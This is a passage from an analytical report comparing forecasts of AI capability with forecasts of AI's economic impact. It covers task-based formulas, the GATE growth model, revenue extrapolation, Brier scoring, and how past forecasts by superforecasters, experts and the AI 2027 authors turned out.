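| Substantial | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 | 3.2% | 8.3% |
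| Extreme | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 | 14.4% | 32% |

Multiplying the first two numbers in each row gives 4%, 12% and 30% as the shares of the economy's tasks done with AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts unemployment in 2030 at 4.6% in the substantial scenario and nearly 12% in the extreme one. The full model gives a productivity gain of 13.4% in the extreme scenario, compared with 14.4% from multiplication. The shortcut is therefore only slightly off even for a very large change, and errors in the inputs matter far more than the error it introduces.

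Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. The median answers were close to the substantial scenario. Such answers can supply inputs for the formula, but few respondents could have had evidence about how fast firms in industries other than their own will adopt AI.

To forecast an effect from a milestone with this method, a forecaster has to decide which input the milestone changes, and the formula doesn't show how. A gold medal in mathematics might raise the exposed share, the saving per task or neither. The formula also doesn't predict when the gain will arrive. The ten-year period is a choice, and a gain in year nine counts the same as one in year two. The formula leaves out new products, because they have no current cost to reduce. Aghion and Bunel point out that it also leaves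 out AI's help in producing ideas, and that weak competition among AI suppliers could lower the gain. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks are a bottleneck. The model leaves out robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so they call the research effect a likely lower bound and stop the analysis at 2030.

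### Growth models with automation

The task-based formula requires an assumption about how widely people use AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a growth model with three connected modules, is meant to derive this from investment.

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into hardware and software. The result is "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.
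2. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. Training larger models widens the range of tasks, and running more copies adds workers.
3. Digital workers, people, machines and a fixed resource such as land produce the economy's output. People consume some of it, and the rest pays for more chips, research and ordinary machinery.

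The model produces a path for GDP, consumption, investment and automation. Because the third module feeds the first, growth can accelerate. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximize the total value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much computing each level of automation will require. In an optional extension, investors are unsure of this and learn from results, which should make them invest more cautiously. In another, they undervalue research because some of its benefits go to others.

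Users of the model can set more than forty parameters. One that matters a lot is the effective compute required for full automation. Raising this requirement a thousandfold delays full automation by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by more than six years if it grows threefold a year. Nobody has observed full automation, so researchers can't determine this requirement from existing data.

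Forecasts also depend on how well AI's work can substitute for human work. In Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, unlimited output on 90% of tasks multiplies total output by 10 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but only by 2.7 if it is 0.3. In *GATE*, the choice of elasticity also affects investment, because a planner who expects a smaller return builds fewer data centres. The treatment of displaced workers has a similar effect. Users can assume that these workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they never work again, and the truth is presumably in between.

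The costs of expanding quickly, the returns to research and the physical limits on hardware determine how fast the feedback loop can run. If doubling chip production within a year is very expensive, the planner spreads the expansion over a longer period, and growth rises later and more gradually.

*GATE* treats progress in algorithms as a single number and leaves out the supply of training data. Its list of tasks never changes, so it can't represent the new work that appears when old work becomes cheap. It also omits productivity growth from sources other than AI. Its most serious omission for forecasting the gap between capability and effect is probably the firm. It includes delays in building chips, data centres and other capital, but nothing like the years that factory owners spent learning to use electric motors. The model is therefore better suited to estimating how fast AI could transform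 an economy whose firms were eager to use it than to predicting when AI will transform a particular industry.

Complex models are also hard to check by looking at their results. When Claude rebuilt the *GATE* website for Epoch AI, growth in its version started at 5 to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation advanced and then recovered. Mistakes in the code had put growth far below the real model's main scenario, but the Epoch AI writer said most economists would probably find the faulty result more plausible than the original.

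### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is attractive to forecasters because it measures what customers have spent. Customers pay only for AI that they can get, can fit into their work and expect to benefit from, so revenue reflects several steps that benchmarks leave out.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* links the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which gives

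**future revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)**

The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, so each point corresponds to about 17% more revenue. Tying revenue to the index instead of the calendar is useful because if a shortage of data centres slows the models' improvement, the forecast revenue growth slows too.

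The AI Futures Project uses the link indirectly. Its forecasters guess how much the leading company will earn when it first has an automated coder, find the index score that corresponds to that revenue, and take the date when the index is projected to reach that score. Kokotajlo was struck that this gave nearly the same date as the methods based on uplift and time horizons. The three methods are less independent than they look, because the same person chose the parameters and all three use the same projection of computing power and algorithms. The forecasters acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

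The trend cannot continue for more than a few years, and past data cannot show when growth will slow. A company earning $50 billion a year would earn $50 trillion after three more years of tenfold growth, more than the GDP of the United States. The forecasters expect a slowdown and so use a range of fivefold to sevenfold growth, but even at sixfold growth the company would earn about $11 trillion, around a third of US GDP. They also note that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, neither of which the index measures.

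Even a perfect revenue forecast would measure only what customers pay for AI, which can be far from its effect on output. Suppose a contract review costs $200 when a lawyer does it, and an AI does it equally well for $2. The AI company records $2 in revenue and society saves $198. If a competitor then cuts the price to 50 cents, revenue from that review falls by three quarters while the saving grows to $199.50. Competition among AI companies could therefore keep revenue modest during a very large economic change. Free users widen the gap because they add nothing to subscription revenue.

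Revenue can also overstate the effect. If a firm replaces staff costing $1 million with AI that costs the same and does the same work, the AI company's revenue rises by $1 million, but the firm produces nothing extra. GDP rises only if the dismissed workers find other useful work. Some revenue also comes from customers experimenting with tools that they will later drop. When a customer switches AI companies, the new supplier's revenue grows without any change in the economy.

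To estimate productivity gains from AI revenue, a forecaster needs to know the return on each dollar spent. If firms spend 0.2% of GDP on AI and each dollar saves $1.50 of other costs, the net gain is 0.1% of GDP. If each dollar saves $5, the gain is 0.8%. Company accounts record the spending but not the savings, which have to be measured with the same kind of trial that measures uplift. A forecaster can use revenue growth to detect that customers in an industry have started to find AI useful, usually well before the productivity statistics move, but not to estimate how much more those customers produce.

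### What would move first

For each method, some quantity should change before the main forecast comes true. The quantities below are inferred from how the methods work, and any of them can also change without the forecast coming true.

| Method | What should move first | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks plus gaps | The drop in an AI's score when it gets vague instructions and no tests | Developers may train on the harder version of the benchmark |
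| Repeated trials | The number of corrections before the worker can use the output | The worker may have become better at giving instructions |
| Task-based economics | The share of exposed tasks where firms keep using AI after a trial | AI may be present in the task but save little |
| Growth models | Spending on chips and data centres | Investors may be wrong about demand |
| Revenue | Spending by existing customers after their first contract ends | Higher prices can raise spending without any extra use |

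Spending on chips probably changes first, because companies must build data centres before they can run the models. It is also furthest from the effect, since it reflects what investors expect. A firm's continued use of a tool after a trial comes later and is much better evidence, because the firm has already seen what the tool does for it.

By mid-2025, 5.7% of American working hours involved generative AI, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 4% of tasks in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030. An hour counts as involving AI even if the worker asked it a single question, whereas the 4% refers to tasks done with AI at a substantial saving. If surveys measured how much of the task AI did and how long the rest took, the result could be used directly in the formula.

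Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations would force a change of plan. For anyone who expects a long wait for general AI, they suggest two: a system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's latest tests put AI at tasks of about a working week, within a few doublings of the first threshold. On Anthropic's own scale, AI led 26% of the company's research work in August, though this may not be equivalent to the share automated in the second threshold.

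Both triggers concern capability, but for policy on jobs, Sarma and colleagues say that governments can respond to observed effects, such as displaced workers and changes in productivity. That is sensible if the effects build up slowly. On Korinek and colleagues' extreme path, however, nearly all the change comes between 2027 and 2030, and a government that waited for a clear signal in the annual statistics might have only a year or two left to act. Quarterly data on whether firms are keeping AI and reorganising around it would give an earlier signal, if somebody collected them.

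## How forecasts of capability and of impact have fared

Checking past forecasts is a direct test of whether AI's impact has been harder to predict than its capability, but fewer impact forecasts can be checked so far. Forecasts of test scores come due every few months, while most forecasts of AI's economic effects run to 2030 or later. The impact forecasts that can be judged today mostly concern jobs, AI companies' revenue and the share of code that AI writes.

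### How to score a forecast

When a forecaster gives an event a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

**Brier score = (probability − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy) and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on a set of questions about real-world events. The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

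A benchmark forecast is easy to check against the score the developer publishes, often on the day the model comes out. Forecasts of impact are harder to check, because agencies publish economic statistics months later and then revise them. The statistics also measure only the economy as it is, whereas AI's effect is the difference between that economy and one without AI, which nobody can observe.

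Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, met this problem when they looked for something to bet on. A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad was much simpler than one on economic growth. In the discussion below Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and agree that automation had caused the growth. Yudkowsky could win only once the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years, which Christiano conceded was unsatisfying.

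### Forecasts of the Olympiad gold medal

Even this simple question caused confusion. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, but Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano explained the difference on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* The market resolved to yes, and Christiano agreed.

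The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts a similar question in a tournament from June to October 2022. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2021 | An AI built before the contest wins gold in 2022–2025 | 8% | 0.85 |
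| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | AI is technically capable of gold by the end of 2025 | 16% or more | 0.71 or less |
| Subject experts | Mid-2022 | AI wins gold when it did | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Superforecasters | Mid-2022 | AI wins gold when it did | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All of them would have scored better with a forecast of 50%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those four contests under contest conditions. That forecast held up better, because neither medal-winning model solved problem 6 in 2025, and AlphaProof, which solved a very hard problem in 2024, took days instead of the hours allowed.

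Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. That is a modest change for a result he had given a one-in-twelve chance. He explained that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, which had little economic importance, so success there would be weak evidence about progress in fields where companies were already spending heavily.

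The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI progress on other tests. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers three more benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

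The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A laboratory can raise a benchmark score by itself, but a carbon-capture plant needs a site, financing and a paying customer. These two results fit the idea that people underestimate how fast technology is invented and overestimate how fast it is deployed, though they come from a different industry than AI.

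Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly. It would be less useful for forecasting an Olympiad medal, where there was little trend to extend.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

One survey asked the same people about both capability and impact. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the final results. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills and OSWorld tests simple computer use. The last column, calculated from those results, is the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast.

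| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
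| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The two largest errors are on the two questions about impact. If errors fell on the seven questions at random, that would happen one time in 21. But part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. From the correct starting point, that growth would have given about $22 billion and a ratio of 1.6, a smaller miss than the one on Cybench. The outdated figure explains about half of the error, measured as a ratio, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

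The benchmark forecasts had advantages too. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already reached 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so late respondents had less left to predict. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, while revenue has no fixed maximum. The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified may have been even lower, because a model that failed every problem with the bad tests that OpenAI's audit later found would score no more than 84%, below the median forecast.

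Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question. Such a rating depends on the company's policy as well as on what its models can do. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

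Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. Her forecasts for 2026 were apparently too low on both revenue and time horizon, a measure of capability. She forecast revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, with one chance in five that it would exceed $300 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* together imply about $135 billion by September, though both rely on unnamed sources. She forecast a time horizon of 24 hours, and METR's November tests put the best systems at about a working week.

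### Experts on coding, and the AI 2027 scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

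The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The forecast question also used the best score by any model, so a lucky run could raise the result. Even so, the experts' forecast for 2026 was already too low before the year began.

The panel also underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came within about a year, though the Clay Institute has yet to accept either one.

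People who already expected very fast progress, by contrast, overestimated its pace. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario built partly on a forecast of superhuman coding, in April 2025 and graded its first predictions early the next year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual change in each quantity with the predicted change, and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average over the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group prefers to average over categories.

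AI 2027's forecast was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Progress on METR's time horizon was either on pace or a third slower than predicted, depending on whether it is compared with the scenario's published graph or with its underlying model, which didn't match.

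Their impact predictions were wrong in both directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecast, as with the revenue question, started from a wrong estimate of the present. They had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, when they wrote the scenario.

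### Forecasts of jobs, use and productivity

The best-known forecast of automation, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used an algorithm to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, originality and social skill each requires.

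Thirteen years later, there is no sign of losses on that scale. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to more than 155 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation, but employment in those occupations rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024. The forecast hasn't failed as worded, though, because Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do and declined to predict how many jobs would be lost. They made a capability forecast that many readers took for an impact forecast.

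Exposure to AI may also be a poor guide to which jobs will grow. Karger and colleagues asked economists whether employment in various occupations would rise by 2030, and found no relationship between the economists' answers and a newer measure of exposure to language models.

Company leaders have made bolder claims with shorter deadlines. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, his company, Anthropic, put Claude's share of its code at more than 80%, and it had adopted AI coding far earlier than most firms. His forecast was therefore too early for the industry, but perhaps only a year or so too early for Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in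 ten executives saw no measurable gain in productivity, but "might" and "materially" make Altman's forecast too vague to score. Hinton's remark about radiologists was clearer, and when its five-year deadline passed in 2021, the number of radiologists had not fallen.

Productivity forecasts matter most here, and none has resolved. Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel expect 0.68. After two years, the productivity levels implied by these forecasts differ by only 1.2 points. If growth normally varies by about a point from year to year, chance alone would move the level by about 1.4 points over those two years. After ten years, the forecasts differ by 6.1 points and chance would move the level by about 3.2, so the data could begin to favour one of them in the mid-2030s. Even then, economists would have to agree on how fast productivity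 would have grown without AI.

### What the expert panels expect now

People can make the same growth forecast for different reasons. Suppose three people all expect 2.5% growth if AI progress is slow. The first gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens. The second gives it a 10% chance and also expects 4%. The third gives it a 10% chance and expects 10%. Their overall forecasts are 3.25%, 2.65% and 3.25%. The first and second disagree only about capability, meaning how likely rapid progress is. The first and third have the same overall forecast but disagree about both the likelihood of rapid progress and its effect on growth, so their forecasts will be six percentage points apart if it happens.

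Conditional questions reveal such differences. Karger and colleagues asked five groups how likely each pace of AI progress was by 2030 and how much economic growth they expected at each pace. The table combines AI company staff and policy researchers under "AI experts".

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth in the late 2040s | The same, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
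| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts give nearly the same probability of moderate or rapid AI progress, 61% and 62%, but they differ more on economic growth after rapid progress. One group forecasts 3.5% annual growth, which would double an economy in 20 years, and the other forecasts 5.3%, which would double it in about 13. This fits the researchers' finding that individuals also disagree more about AI's effects than about its pace. However, the two groups may divide their probabilities differently between moderate and rapid progress.

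Respondents were told to count AI as having a capability only if it performs as cheaply and reliably as a person, so doubts about cost or errors don't explain their low growth forecasts. Economists do expect large effects on work. If AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is that 55% of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

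These views come from a small and unusual group. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished it were younger and less often cited than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for experience and region changed the results little.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

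The accuracy of their benchmark forecasts doesn't show who is right. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was also almost unrelated to people's views about risks over the rest of the century. A forecaster can predict next year's scores well without being better than others at judging what those scores will lead to.

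### Whether the two records are comparable

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support this, with revenue as a possible exception. Revenue is a large exception, because it grew faster than even AI enthusiasts expected, and the revenue forecast had the clearest outcome of the impact forecasts.

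Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended on the forecaster and on what was being forecast. Superforecasters and outside experts underestimated capability. Among AI enthusiasts, AI Digest's respondents greatly underestimated cybersecurity capability, while *AI 2027* overestimated coding capability. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue. Forecasts were too high for outcomes that depended on many people changing what they think or do, such as public concern and the use of AI agents in ordinary firms. Impact therefore doesn't always come later than people expect, though customers' spending may have risen sooner than expected partly because much of it pays for trials and not yet for results.

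The samples also differ in ways that make capability look easier to forecast than impact. Most of the accurate benchmark forecasts were for one year ahead, and the three-year forecasts made in 2022 were poor. No one-year impact forecast did as badly as the superforecasters on the Olympiad. The bold claims about jobs and agents are well known because they were bold, and nobody has collected the cautious ones made at the same time. *AI 2027* graded its own forecasts, although it published the calculations.

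One handicap in forecasting impact seems to be that people often don't know the present value of what they are predicting. Respondents to AI Digest's survey began from a revenue total that was about a quarter too low. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Benchmark forecasters, by contrast, start from a published score. Better measurement would remove much of this handicap, even if AI's future impact were no easier to foresee.

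The shortage of resolved forecasts will take longer to fix. Sarma and colleagues list it among the field's main weaknesses. In the 2022 tournament, the AI questions that have resolved concerned benchmarks and other signs of technical progress, while those about employment in rich countries and software's share of American GDP run to 2030. Karger and colleagues' first growth forecasts also come due that year. But if AI progress by 2030 is slow or moderate, as economists think is 86% likely, nobody will be able to score their forecasts of growth under rapid progress.
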